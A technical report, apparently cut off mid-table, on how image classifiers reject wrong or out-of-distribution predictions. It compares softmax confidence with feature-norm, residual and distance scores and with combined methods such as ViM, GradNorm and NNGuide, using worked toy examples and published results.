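# Combining softmax confidence with feature-norm, residual and distance scores to reject wrong predictions

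## What must a rejection score tell apart?

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The list has no entry for "none of these", so an ordinary classifier gives an answer even when the picture belongs to none of its classes. A network trained to separate lions from tigers will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. Selective classification withholds some of the answers so that a person can decide instead, such as a doctor reading a scan or a driver taking over from a self-driving car. It requires a score for every input that is high when the answer should be trusted and low when it should be rejected. Researchers have computed such scores from the network's output probabilities, from the activations inside the network and, more recently, from both together.

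### From features to a score

The last hidden layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector z. The final layer multiplies z by a weight matrix W, which has one row per class, and adds a bias vector b. The results, v = Wz + b, are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

π_i = exp(v_i) / Σ_k exp(v_k)

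The usual confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class. With three classes, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give an MSP of 0.94, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 0.51. The main alternative is the entropy of the whole distribution, H = −Σ π_k log π_k, which is 0.27 in the first case and 1.02 in the second. Entropy rises with uncertainty, so people use −H as the score. An input with half its probability on one class and half on a single rival has the same MSP as an input whose other half is spread over a hundred classes, but a much lower entropy.

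The system accepts a prediction if its score is at least a threshold t and rejects it otherwise. Only the order in which the score ranks the inputs matters, because any rescaling that keeps the order can be undone by moving t. Softmax probabilities can therefore be useful for rejection even though they are poor estimates of the chance that a prediction is correct. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91%. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave its wrong answers an average MSP of 80%. But if we pick one right and one wrong answer of that classifier at random, the right one has the higher MSP 93% of the time.

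Training with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes the softmax output towards the true probability of each class given the image, so the largest output should track the chance that the prediction is right. This argument applies only to images like the training images, because training doesn't constrain the output in this way on other images.

### Three groups of inputs

For this report, a trained classifier's inputs fall into three groups. Correct inputs come from the training distribution, and the classifier gives them the right class. Misclassified inputs come from the same distribution, but the classifier gives them the wrong class. Novel inputs, also called out-of-distribution (OOD), belong to none of the trained classes. For the lion and tiger network, a lion labelled "tiger" is misclassified, while a leopard and an aeroplane are both novel, though the leopard is much harder to detect.

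The boundaries between the three groups depend on the task and on the network. A new breed of dog is novel to a classifier of dog breeds but not to one that only separates dogs from cats. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which that particular model is right, so the ideal filter changes whenever the model does. Some inputs fit none of the three groups well. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an ape-or-bear classifier that meets a breed of ape absent from its training data. The correct label is one of the classifier's classes, but the picture comes from a shifted distribution.

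Two research fields divide the three groups differently. Misclassification detection separates correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones and leaves out novel inputs. Novelty detection separates novel inputs from all in-distribution inputs, including the misclassified ones. A system that has to avoid wrong answers needs a different division. It should accept correctly classified inputs and reject both misclassified and novel ones, which it doesn't need to tell apart.

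Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, called this joint task "unknown detection". Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, renamed it selective classification with OOD data (SCOD) to stress that the main goal is classification. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, complain that most work still evaluates the two problems separately.

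### A better novelty detector can be a worse filter

The difference in grouping can reverse the ranking of two scores. An invented example has two scores and ten inputs, of which six are classified correctly, two are misclassified and two are novel.

| Group | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 | the same |
| Misclassified | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Novel | 0.84, 0.50 | the same |

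Score B differs from score A only in ranking the two misclassified inputs higher, among the correctly classified ones. Three standard measures show the effect.

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random input that should be accepted above a random one that should be rejected. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. For novelty detection, pairing each of the eight in-distribution inputs with each of the two novel ones gives 16 pairs. Score A orders 11 correctly (69%) and score B orders 15 (94%). For the joint task, pairing each of the six correctly classified inputs with each of the other four gives 24 pairs. Score A orders 23 correctly (96%) and score B orders 18 (75%).

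FPR@95 sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the inputs it should accept, then measures the share of the other inputs that it also accepts. In this small example, 95% rounds up to all of the inputs that should be accepted. Under novelty detection, score A needs a threshold of 0.40 to accept the misclassified inputs, so it also accepts both novel inputs (100%). Score B can use a threshold of 0.80, which accepts one novel input (50%). Under the joint task, both scores use a threshold of 0.80, and score A accepts one of the four inputs it should reject (25%), while score B accepts three (75%).

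AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all acceptance rates. Here that means accepting the top-scoring input, then the top two, and so on up to all ten, and counting each accepted novel input as an error. Score A has an AURC of 0.129 and score B has 0.218, where lower is better. Even a perfect ranking would give 0.113, because four of the classifier's ten answers are wrong.

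| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection, AUROC | 69% | 94% |
| Novelty detection, FPR@95 | 100% | 50% |
| Correct against novel only, AUROC | 92% | 92% |
| Correct against misclassified only, AUROC | 100% | 58% |
| Joint task, AUROC | 96% | 75% |
| Joint task, FPR@95 | 25% | 75% |
| Joint task, AURC | 0.129 | 0.218 |

The third row shows that score B is no better than score A at telling novel inputs from correctly classified ones. Its whole gain at novelty detection comes from failing to flag the classifier's own mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues criticize the standard protocol for novelty detection because it rewards this failure. When they compared scores from the separate fields on a wide range of failures, plain softmax confidence performed best overall.

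The energy score, a popular novelty detector, behaves much like the invented score B. It is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, compared it with MSP on ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on 200 ImageNet classes. With nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection as the novel inputs, energy was the better novelty detector. But it was no better than MSP at separating correct from novel inputs (AUROC of 94.1% against 94.2%), and it was worse at separating correct from misclassified inputs (82% against 90%).

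Kim and colleagues had found the same pattern. On their ImageNet benchmark, OpenMax, a method that re-estimates softmax outputs to make room for unknown classes, raised the AUROC for one set of novel images from 83% to 88% and hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. But its AURC worsened from 0.042 to 0.059 on in-distribution images alone, and it also worsened on the joint task.

AUROC depends on which inputs the classifier gets wrong, so each network is tested on a different set of errors, and a bad network can score well if many of its mistakes are easy to spot. It is a fair way to compare several scores on one fixed network, which is how most of the work on combining scores uses it. AURC takes accuracy into account, which is why Kim and colleagues chose it, but it penalizes confident errors very heavily. In a list of ten inputs ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place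 adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a flaw and propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs. The first-place error then adds 0.10, and scores A and B come out at 0.11 and 0.16. Their order stays the same here, but on five of the paper's six datasets the change altered the ranking of real scores.

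Papers also define coverage differently. Kim and colleagues use the share of all inputs, including novel ones, that are accepted, whereas Li and colleagues use the share of in-distribution inputs that are accepted. Under the second definition, the AURC is 0.110 for score A and 0.175 for score B. AURCs from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers define coverage the same way.

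### How many novel inputs, and what each mistake costs

The invented example had two novel inputs in ten and treated every accepted error alike. In a real deployment, neither the share of novel inputs nor the relative severity of the errors is fixed in advance. Xia and Bouganis model the inputs as a mixture, with a share α from the training distribution and a share 1 − α novel. An accepted input has a loss of 0 if it is classified correctly, β if it is misclassified and 1 − β if it is novel, with β between 0 and 1. The selective risk is the average loss per accepted input, and the aim is to make it small at a given threshold.

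With the threshold at 0.80 in the example, where α is 0.8, score A accepts seven inputs, one of them novel, for a risk of (1 − β)/7. Score B accepts nine, one novel and two misclassified, for a risk of (1 + β)/9. At β = 0.5 the risks are 0.071 and 0.167, so score A is better. Score B has the lower risk once β falls below one eighth, because accepted misclassified inputs then add little to the total penalty but still increase the number of inputs it is averaged over. The joint task reduces to novelty detection at β = 0, where misclassified inputs carry no penalty, and to misclassification detection at β = 1, where only they do. Someone who prefers a pure novelty detector for a working classifier is therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that the classifier's own errors hardly matter.

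Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrange the same quantities a little differently. They minimise

(1 − c) · P_in(wrong and accepted) + c · P_out(accepted)

subject to a budget on the share of all inputs that the system may reject. Here c is the cost of letting a novel input through, and P_in and P_out are probabilities under the training distribution and the novel one. The mixture share enters only through the budget, since a stream full of novel inputs uses it up faster. A budget suits a system whose rejected inputs go to human reviewers with limited hours.

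The share of novel images in the test set has a large effect on reported numbers. The ImageNet benchmark of Kim and colleagues has 10,000 in-distribution test images and 34,792 novel ones, so a system that accepts everything is wrong at least 78% of the time, even if it classifies every in-distribution image correctly. MSP has an AURC of 0.586 on this benchmark, compared with 0.042 for the same network on the in-distribution images alone.

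The balance between misclassified and novel inputs in the risk also changes which score performs best. When Xia and Bouganis varied α and β separately, MSP was best where misclassified inputs dominated the risk, with α or β close to 1. The other scores improved relative to MSP as either fell, by an amount that depended on the novel images. On images far from the training classes, such as satellite photographs and tissue slides, energy clearly overtook MSP once novel inputs made up a large enough share of the inputs. On images closer to the training classes, energy did worse than MSP at every setting they tried.

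The operator of a classifier can choose β by deciding how bad each kind of mistake is, but they aren't given α and usually don't know what the novel inputs will look like. So a score that improves on MSP a little across most mixtures seems a better choice than one that improves on it a lot in some mixtures and does worse in others.

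## What do feature norms, residuals and distances show that softmax confidence misses?

A score can improve on MSP only if it uses information that MSP lacks. The classifier computes MSP from the feature vector z in three steps (logits, probabilities, the largest probability), and each step discards some information about the image.

### What disappears between z and MSP

In a ResNet-50, the feature vector z has 2,048 entries, and a classifier with 200 classes has 200 logits. The weight matrix W maps 2,048 dimensions to 200, so it sends at least 1,848 independent directions to zero. These directions span the null space of W, and moving z any distance along them changes no logit.

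Softmax loses one more dimension. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

exp(v_i + c) / Σ_k exp(v_k + c) = exp(c) exp(v_i) / (exp(c) Σ_k exp(v_k)) = π_i

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 103 and 101 give the same probabilities as 3 and 1. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) score then uses only the largest of these probabilities.

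Suppose the lion and tiger network has just three features, which respond to manes, stripes and open sky. Sky doesn't help to tell lions from tigers, so its weights are zero. The lion row of W is (1, 0, 0), the tiger row is (0, 1, 0), and there is no bias. A photograph of a lion gives z = (3, 1, 0.2). An aeroplane happens to activate the mane and stripe features as much as the lion does, and gives z = (3, 1, 6). A blurred fox gives z = (2, 0, 0.2). The lion and tiger logits are 3 and 1 for both the lion and the aeroplane, and 2 and 0 for the fox. The lion logit is 2 higher in each case, so the MSP is 0.88 for all three images, and no score computed from the probabilities can separate them. The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, so it can separate the fox (2.13) from the other two, but it is 3.13 for both the lion and the aeroplane.

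Null spaces cause problems in real networks too. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that altered images drastically while changing z only within the null space. The altered images looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier stayed confident. Wang and colleagues also tested a score that measures how much of z's length lies outside the null space. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, this score separated photographs of textures from ImageNet images with an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 79.8% for MSP.

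The size of the classifier's null space depends on the network. A vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes may have no null space. In that case, MSP loses information mostly by reducing the probabilities to a single number.

In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) split the feature vector z differently, into a part parallel to the predicted class's row of W and a remainder at right angles to it. They describe the remainder as what the classifier discards, but this is an overstatement because the remainder still affects the logits of the other classes. Among training images of one class, the remainders point in a similar direction, and about 13 images per class are enough to estimate it. The remainders of novel images that the network assigns to that class tend to point in other directions.

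### Four scores from the feature vector

The residual and the two distances below tend to rise with novelty, so they carry a minus sign when they serve as scores.

The **feature norm** is the sum of the absolute values of z:

‖z‖₁ = Σ_i |z_i|

In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) measured how far the softmax output is from a uniform distribution and took the gradient of that quantity with respect to the final layer's weights. For the weight connecting feature i to class j, the gradient is z_i times a factor that depends only on π_j. The sum of the gradient's absolute values over all the weights is therefore the product of ‖z‖₁ and a function of the probabilities alone. They used this product as their score, which has problems that the next section discusses. Summing absolute values also worked better than taking the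 Euclidean norm, which gives large entries extra weight.

The **residual** measures how much of z lies outside the region where training features vary. The recipe of Wang and colleagues has four steps.

1. Move the origin of feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. The logits are then W(z − o), with no bias term.
2. Collect the shifted feature vectors of many training images as the rows of a matrix X, and find the eigenvectors of XᵀX. A large eigenvalue marks a direction in which the training features extend a long way from the origin.
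3. Keep the D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They span the principal subspace.
4. Put the remaining eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix R. The residual is ‖Rᵀ(z − o)‖₂, the length of the part of z outside the principal subspace.

For networks with more than 1,500 features they set D to 1,000, which leaves 1,048 directions for the residual in a ResNet-50. Their combined score changed little over a wide range of D. The principal subspace depends on the training features and the null space depends on the weights, so the residual directions needn't match the null space. A feature that varies a lot in training, such as background colour, can contribute nothing to the residual even if it has no effect on the logits.

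The **Mahalanobis distance** compares z with the mean feature vector μ_k of each class:

min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here Σ is the covariance of the training features around their own class means. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the formula assumes each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a displacement count for more in directions where the training features vary little. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a displacement of 1 along the first axis adds 0.25 to the distance, and the same displacement along the second adds 100.

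The **nearest-neighbour distance** makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length one, computes the Euclidean distance from the test vector z to each stored training vector, and takes the k-th smallest. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends on the direction of z but not its original length.

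All four can be computed for the toy network. Suppose the average lion in the training set has z = (3, 1, 0), the average tiger has (1, 3, 0), and the variances of the three features are 1, 1 and 0.04. The principal subspace is then the plane spanned by the mane and stripe features, and the residual is the size of the sky feature. To keep the arithmetic short, the nearer class mean stands in for the k-th neighbour. The last column adds a lion in striped shadow with z = (2, 2.1, 0.2), which the network misclassifies as a tiger by a small margin.

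| | Lion | Aeroplane | Blurred fox | Lion in striped shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | lion | lion | lion | tiger |
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Feature norm | 4.2 | 10 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Residual | 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 900 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.06 | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The residual flags the aeroplane but is the same for the fox and the lion. The norm flags the fox but ranks the aeroplane as the most familiar image of all. Both distances place the aeroplane far away and the fox a little way off.

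MSP does much better than the norm and the residual on the misclassified lion. The picture has a normal amount of mane, a normal amount of stripe and hardly any sky, so z has an ordinary length and lies in the usual plane. The only unusual thing is that the two logits are nearly equal. Xia and Bouganis expected this weakness because the norm, the residual and the neighbour distance don't depend on which class the final layer chooses or by how much.

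### Why novel images tend to have short feature vectors

The blurred fox has a small norm because it activates few of the features that the network learned, which is how *T2FNorm* (2023) explains small norms in general. Many networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, so a positive activation means the image contains some pattern from the training data. An image with few of those patterns leaves most entries of z at or near zero.

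Training adds to the effect, according to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022). Once the network classifies a training image correctly, lengthening z is enough to reduce the cross-entropy loss further. For the toy lion, doubling z changes the logits from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 and cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the feature vectors of training images, but not those of images outside the training set.

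*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that novel inputs gathered around a single point in the feature space of trained networks, and that an input's distance from this point measured how novel it was. This finding fits both accounts. If the point lies near the origin, the distance is close to the feature norm.

A short feature vector already tends to lower MSP, so the norm isn't entirely new information. Softmax ignores a change in the logits only when it moves every logit by the same amount, so Wang and colleagues overstate the point when they write that softmax discards the norm of the logits. If the feature vector shrinks by half, the gaps between the logits shrink too, and the toy lion's MSP falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The norm adds information when z is short but the gap between the top logits stays wide, as with the fox.

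For the same reason, *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) treats the norm as a form of classifier confidence. It points out that a perfect image of a cat can have an unusually large norm, so a model of typical feature vectors would rate the image as unusual. Scaling the feature vectors to length one before fitting the model improved detection of images very different from the training data.

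Novel images don't always have small norms. *Block Selection Method* mentions that unrecognisable patterns and adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network, can strongly activate its filters. Müller and Hein (2025) object in *Mahalanobis++* that most of the evidence for the rule comes from simple networks and very long training, and that it doesn't hold in general. On some architectures, the norm is misleading.

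The norm also interferes with the Mahalanobis distance, in the opposite direction. The Mahalanobis distance models each class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, which would make the lengths of a class's feature vectors cluster tightly around one value. Müller and Hein found that in a SwinV2 transformer the lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. Vectors with small norms got small Mahalanobis distances whether the image was novel or not. Artificially shortening the feature vectors of novel images made the images harder to detect, and lengthening the vectors made them easier to detect. A plain black picture produces little activation and a short feature vector, so the feature norm flags it but the Mahalanobis distance can pass it as familiar.

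To fix this, they scale all feature vectors to length one before estimating the means and the covariance. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models and five sets of novel images, FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for MSP. The SwinV2 network had failed ten of 17 tests with synthetic noise and similar images, and after normalising it failed none. Normalising didn't help three of the models, two of which already had well-behaved norms. These results are for novelty detection, so they don't show whether the new score is better at catching the classifier's mistakes.

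### How the scores do alone

In their 2024 paper, Xia and Bouganis measured how well each score separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones and from ten sets of novel images. They averaged the results over five ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The networks misclassified 19% of the test images. The nearest-neighbour score used 12,500 stored training vectors and k = 10. The table shows AUROC in percent. The Mahalanobis column comes from the supplement to the paper's 2022 version, which didn't yet include the satellite images.

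| Images to reject | MSP | Norm | Residual | Mahalanobis | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 90 | 48 | 48 | 50 | 69 |
| Novel: similar ImageNet classes | 86 | 52 | 44 | 47 | 68 |
| Novel: Caltech objects | 91 | 70 | 48 | 50 | 86 |
| Novel: varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 92 | 72 | 60 | 64 | 87 |
| Novel: plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 94 | 86 | 40 | 47 | 85 |
| Novel: textures | 93 | 89 | 83 | 85 | 98 |
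| Novel: satellite images | 96 | 88 | 58 | – | 97 |
| Novel: colonoscopy frames | 96 | 77 | 38 | 41 | 95 |
| Novel: tissue slides | 95 | 97 | 54 | 58 | 99 |
| Novel: random noise | 89 | 97 | 91 | 94 | 100 |
| Novel: ImageNet-O | 83 | 63 | 68 | 69 | 87 |

The norm, the residual and the Mahalanobis distance are no better than guessing at finding misclassified images. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions, the norm accepts 95% of wrong ones and the residual 96%, compared with 88% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 52% for MSP. The nearest-neighbour distance probably beats guessing because some misclassified images are unusual examples of their class, so few training images closely resemble them.

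The results for novel images vary much more. The nearest-neighbour distance beats MSP on five of the ten sets, the norm on two, and the residual and the Mahalanobis distance only on noise. The residual and Mahalanobis scores rise and fall together across the ten sets, which makes sense because both react strongly to movement in directions where the training features hardly vary. Some of their AUROCs are well below 50%. The residual's AUROC of 40% on iNaturalist means that the plant and animal images usually have smaller residuals than correctly classified ImageNet images do.

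The results differ widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. Across the five networks, two standard deviations of AUROC are 14 points for the residual on colonoscopy frames and almost 5 points for the norm on noise.

The ranking of the scores also depends on the architecture. Averaged over the ten novel sets, the residual scored 58% on the ResNet-50, 40% on a MobileNetV2 and 70% on a DenseNet-121. The nearest-neighbour distance stayed between 88% and 90% on all three, which are convolutional networks. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, however, Yang and colleagues measured 45% for nearest neighbours and 80% for MSP. They attribute the low nearest-neighbour score to the fact that, in high-dimensional spaces, a few training points become the nearest neighbours of many others, which makes novel points look misleadingly close to the training data.

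The residual and the Mahalanobis distance look much better in tests by Wang and colleagues, who used a ResNetV2-101 that Google had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Averaged over four sets of novel images, AUROC was 84% for the residual, 87% for the Mahalanobis distance and 77% for MSP. Xia and Bouganis saw the same improvement on that network and suspect that its unusual normalisation layers are the cause. Wang and colleagues' comparison also favours the feature scores because it tests only novelty detection.

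The performance of the Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on how it is implemented. Huang and colleagues tested it on the same kind of network, using features from intermediate layers as well as the last one, and got an AUROC of 46% on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues used only the last layer and got 86%. When they added the lower layers, their average AUROC over the four sets fell from 87% to 56%.

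### Which novel images the feature scores add

A feature score can be much worse than MSP on its own and still be useful. Suppose a score ranks a fifth of the novel images below every correctly classified one and places the rest at random. Its AUROC is only 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. But if softmax is confident about that fifth, the score catches images that would pass any reasonable MSP threshold. A feature score adds information when it separates novel from correct images that have the same MSP, which stand-alone AUROCs don't measure.

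Some of this is to be expected from how the scores are built. The residual and the neighbour distance respond to changes in z that don't affect the probabilities, while MSP responds to how close the leading logits are. The scores still overlap somewhat. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.30 and 0.40 between the energy score and their own score, which measures how well the remainder of z matches the typical direction for the predicted class. They call the failures of the two approximately independent. A correlation of that size means this overstates their independence, but it is low enough that one score could catch much of what the other misses.

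The gain from feature scores depends on the novel images. The ImageNet classes in the first novel row are about as similar to the training classes as a cricket is to a grasshopper. Their images combine familiar patterns in familiar ways, so their features are ordinary and all four feature scores do badly. MSP does best, at 86%, because the network often splits its probability between two similar classes. Xia and Bouganis conclude that softmax scores suit this kind of novelty best. Textures, tissue slides and noise differ in kind from photographs of objects, and their features fall where those of training images never do.

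The residual behaves the same way on Google's network. Wang and colleagues measured an average residual of 8.2 for textures and 4.7 for iNaturalist, the lowest average among their four novel sets. The residual had a higher AUROC than MSP on textures (98% against 80%) but a lower one on iNaturalist (77% against 88%). They suggest that telling species apart depends on fine differences between classes, which a score without any class information can't capture.

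ImageNet-O consists of images selected because a trained ResNet handled them badly. MSP is therefore bound to do poorly on it, so beating MSP there is weaker evidence for a feature score than it seems. The nearest-neighbour distance also won on textures, satellite images, tissue slides and noise, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on ImageNet-O.

At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the nearest-neighbour distance on the ResNet-50 accepts 1% of the noise images, and MSP accepts 57%. On iNaturalist, the distance accepts 66% of the images, and MSP accepts 33%. Replacing MSP with the distance would therefore reject more noise but accept more iNaturalist images, and it would also accept most of the classifier's own mistakes.

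## What goes wrong when the two scores are simply added or multiplied?

MSP detects many of a classifier's mistakes, and the feature scores detect some novel images that MSP misses, so combining them is an obvious next step. The simplest way is to add or multiply the two scores.

Each image can be plotted as a point, with its primary (softmax-based) score on the horizontal axis and its secondary (feature-based) score on the vertical axis, both oriented so that higher means more acceptable. For each rule, the points whose combined score equals the threshold form a boundary, and the system accepts the images above and to the right of it. With MSP alone, the boundary is a vertical line because the secondary score makes no difference.

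### Adding the scores

A sum has the form C = S₁ + cS₂, where c is a fixed positive weight. Its boundary is a straight line that slopes down to the right, so one extra unit of S₂ always makes up for a loss of c units of S₁. With MSP as the primary score and c = 0.1, an image with an MSP of 0.95 and a secondary score of 0 gets the same combined score, 0.95, as an image with an MSP of 0.55 and a secondary score of 4.

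Adding or multiplying the scores lets a high secondary score make up for low softmax confidence. But neither the feature norm nor the residual can separate correct from misclassified images, so a high value of either is not evidence that the prediction is right. Among in-distribution images, adding either one to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) amounts to adding noise.

A rough calculation shows how much this noise can hurt the detection of mistakes. It assumes that both scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for correct and misclassified images, and that MSP separates the two groups with an AUROC of 90.4%, as it does for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200. Adding an independent secondary score with the same spread and no information about mistakes widens the distributions by a factor of √2 without moving them apart, which lowers the AUROC to 82%. Halving the secondary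 score's weight keeps the AUROC at 88%, but also halves the score's effect on novel images.

The best-known sum is ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, by Wang and colleagues. It adds an imaginary "novel" class to the classifier and gives it a logit computed from the residual, the length of the part of z outside the training features' main subspace:

v₀ = α · residual

The constant α is the average of the largest real logit over many training images, divided by their average residual. This puts v₀ on the same scale as the real logits. The softmax function then runs over all the logits, including v₀, and the probability of the imaginary class is the novelty score. If p is that probability, then −ln(1/p − 1) ranks images in the same order and equals

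α · residual − log Σ_k exp(v_k)

The last term is the energy score. Reversing the sign gives ViM's acceptance score, energy minus α times the residual, which is a sum with energy rather than MSP as the primary score.

Because ViM weights the residual at a fixed rate, α, an ordinary variation in the background can outweigh the difference between a clear prediction and a near tie. Suppose the lion and tiger network's training images have an average largest logit of 3 and an average residual of 0.2, so α is 15. The lion has an energy of 3.13 and a residual of 0.2, so it scores 3.13 − 3 = 0.13. The aeroplane, with its residual of 6, scores −87, so ViM easily rejects an image that MSP can't tell from the lion. The lion in striped shadow, which the network misclassifies, scores −0.26. Another lion, which differs from the original only in having slightly more sky, has a residual of 0.25. Its logits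 and its MSP of 0.88 are the same as the original's, but it scores −0.62, below the misclassified lion.

ViM did very well at novelty detection in tests by Wang and colleagues. On Google's ResNetV2-101, its AUROC averaged 90.9% over four sets of novel images, compared with 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, the next-best method, and 78.5% for energy. On a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger image collection, ViM's lead over energy was much smaller (96.2% against 94.9%). Wang and colleagues also multiplied α by various factors and found their original setting best overall. They write that tuning α for one type of novel image was easy, but improving on all types at once was hard. This is expected with a straight boundary, because α sets its slope everywhere.

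### Multiplying the scores

The product C = S₁ · S₂ has a hyperbolic boundary, S₂ = t/S₁, so multiplying one score by some factor cancels dividing the other by the same factor. If the secondary score is the feature norm, a correct prediction with an MSP of 0.99 and a norm of 40 gets 39.6, while a wrong one with an MSP of 0.80 and a norm of 50 scores higher, at 40. A given change in S₂ also moves the product most where S₁ is high, which is where most correct predictions lie. Xia and Bouganis found that the product separates correct from misclassified images poorly in this region.

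They also point out that adding a constant D to the secondary score changes how a product behaves. The product becomes S₁ · (S₂ + D) = S₁S₂ + D · S₁, so a large D makes the rule behave like S₁ alone. The table shows MSP · (D − residual) for three images from the toy network.

| Constant D | Lion | Lion in shadow (misclassified) | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −5.3 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
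| 100 | 87.8 | 51.9 | 82.7 |

With D = 0, every secondary score is negative, so a higher MSP makes the product lower, and the misclassified lion ranks first. With D = 10, the order is right. With D = 100, the aeroplane scores almost the same as the lion. Only D changes between these cases, and people don't normally think of it as a setting.

When the scores are summed, adding a constant to the secondary score S₂ raises all the combined scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but measuring S₂ in different units changes its weight relative to softmax confidence and can change the ranking. With a product, the units don't affect the ranking but adding a constant to S₂ can, so a sum requires choosing a scale for S₂ and a product requires choosing its zero point.

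**GradNorm**, the score that Huang and colleagues derived from gradients, is a product. It multiplies the feature norm ‖z‖₁ by

V = Σ_j |π_j − 1/K|

where K is the number of classes. V is the distance between the softmax output and a uniform distribution, added up class by class. The norm has a natural zero, so the problem with the constant doesn't arise, but V is a weak measure of whether the prediction is right. With 200 classes, an image with all its probability on one class has V = 1.99. An image split evenly between two classes has V = 1.98, although its MSP is only 0.50. A feature norm 1% longer is therefore enough to rank the undecided image above the certain one. V drops much further, to 0.99, if half the probability is spread thinly over all the other classes. It can detect that kind of uncertainty, but it is nearly blind to a close contest between two similar classes, which is probably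 how many mistakes come about.

**NNGuide**, short for nearest-neighbour guidance, multiplies the energy score by a similarity to training images. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, store the feature vectors z_i of a random 1% of the training images, along with their energy scores s_i. For a test image with feature vector z, the guidance factor is

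G = (1/k) Σ s_i · cos(z_i, z)

where the sum runs over the k stored images with the largest values of s_i · cos(z_i, z), and k is 10. The final score is energy times G. The weights s_i favour neighbours that the network classifies with high energy. An image that resembles only low-energy training images, such as those near the border between two classes, gets a smaller factor. G therefore contains some information about how hard the image is to classify, which the norm and the residual lack.

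Park and colleagues support the method with a proposition that an image is certain to get a score of zero or less if its normalised feature vector is at least 2 away from every stored one. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, and reach that distance only when they point in opposite directions. In a ResNet-50, the entries of z are never negative, so no two normalised vectors can be more than √2 apart and the condition is never met. The experiments support the method better than the proposition does.

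In those experiments, NNGuide improved on the energy score for all four networks trained on ImageNet. Averaged over five sets of novel images, FPR@95 fell from 40% to 28% on a ResNet-50 and from 25% to 17% on a RegNet, a convolutional network pre-trained on more data. On the ResNet-50, ViM and GradNorm did about as well as NNGuide, with AUROCs of 93.0% each against its 92.9%.

NNGuide relies on the energy score never being negative, which the softmax function doesn't guarantee. Subtracting 4 from both of the toy lion's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but lowers its energy from 3.13 to −0.87. A closer match to the training images would then lower the lion's score. The energy scores of common networks are mostly well above zero, so this is mainly a concern for unusual networks.

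### What the merged scores cost on the classifier's own mistakes

These results are all for novelty detection, where a misclassified image counts as one to accept. Xia and Bouganis measured misclassification detection separately, on three kinds of network trained on ImageNet-200. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for separating correctly classified from misclassified images, averaged over five training runs.

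| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
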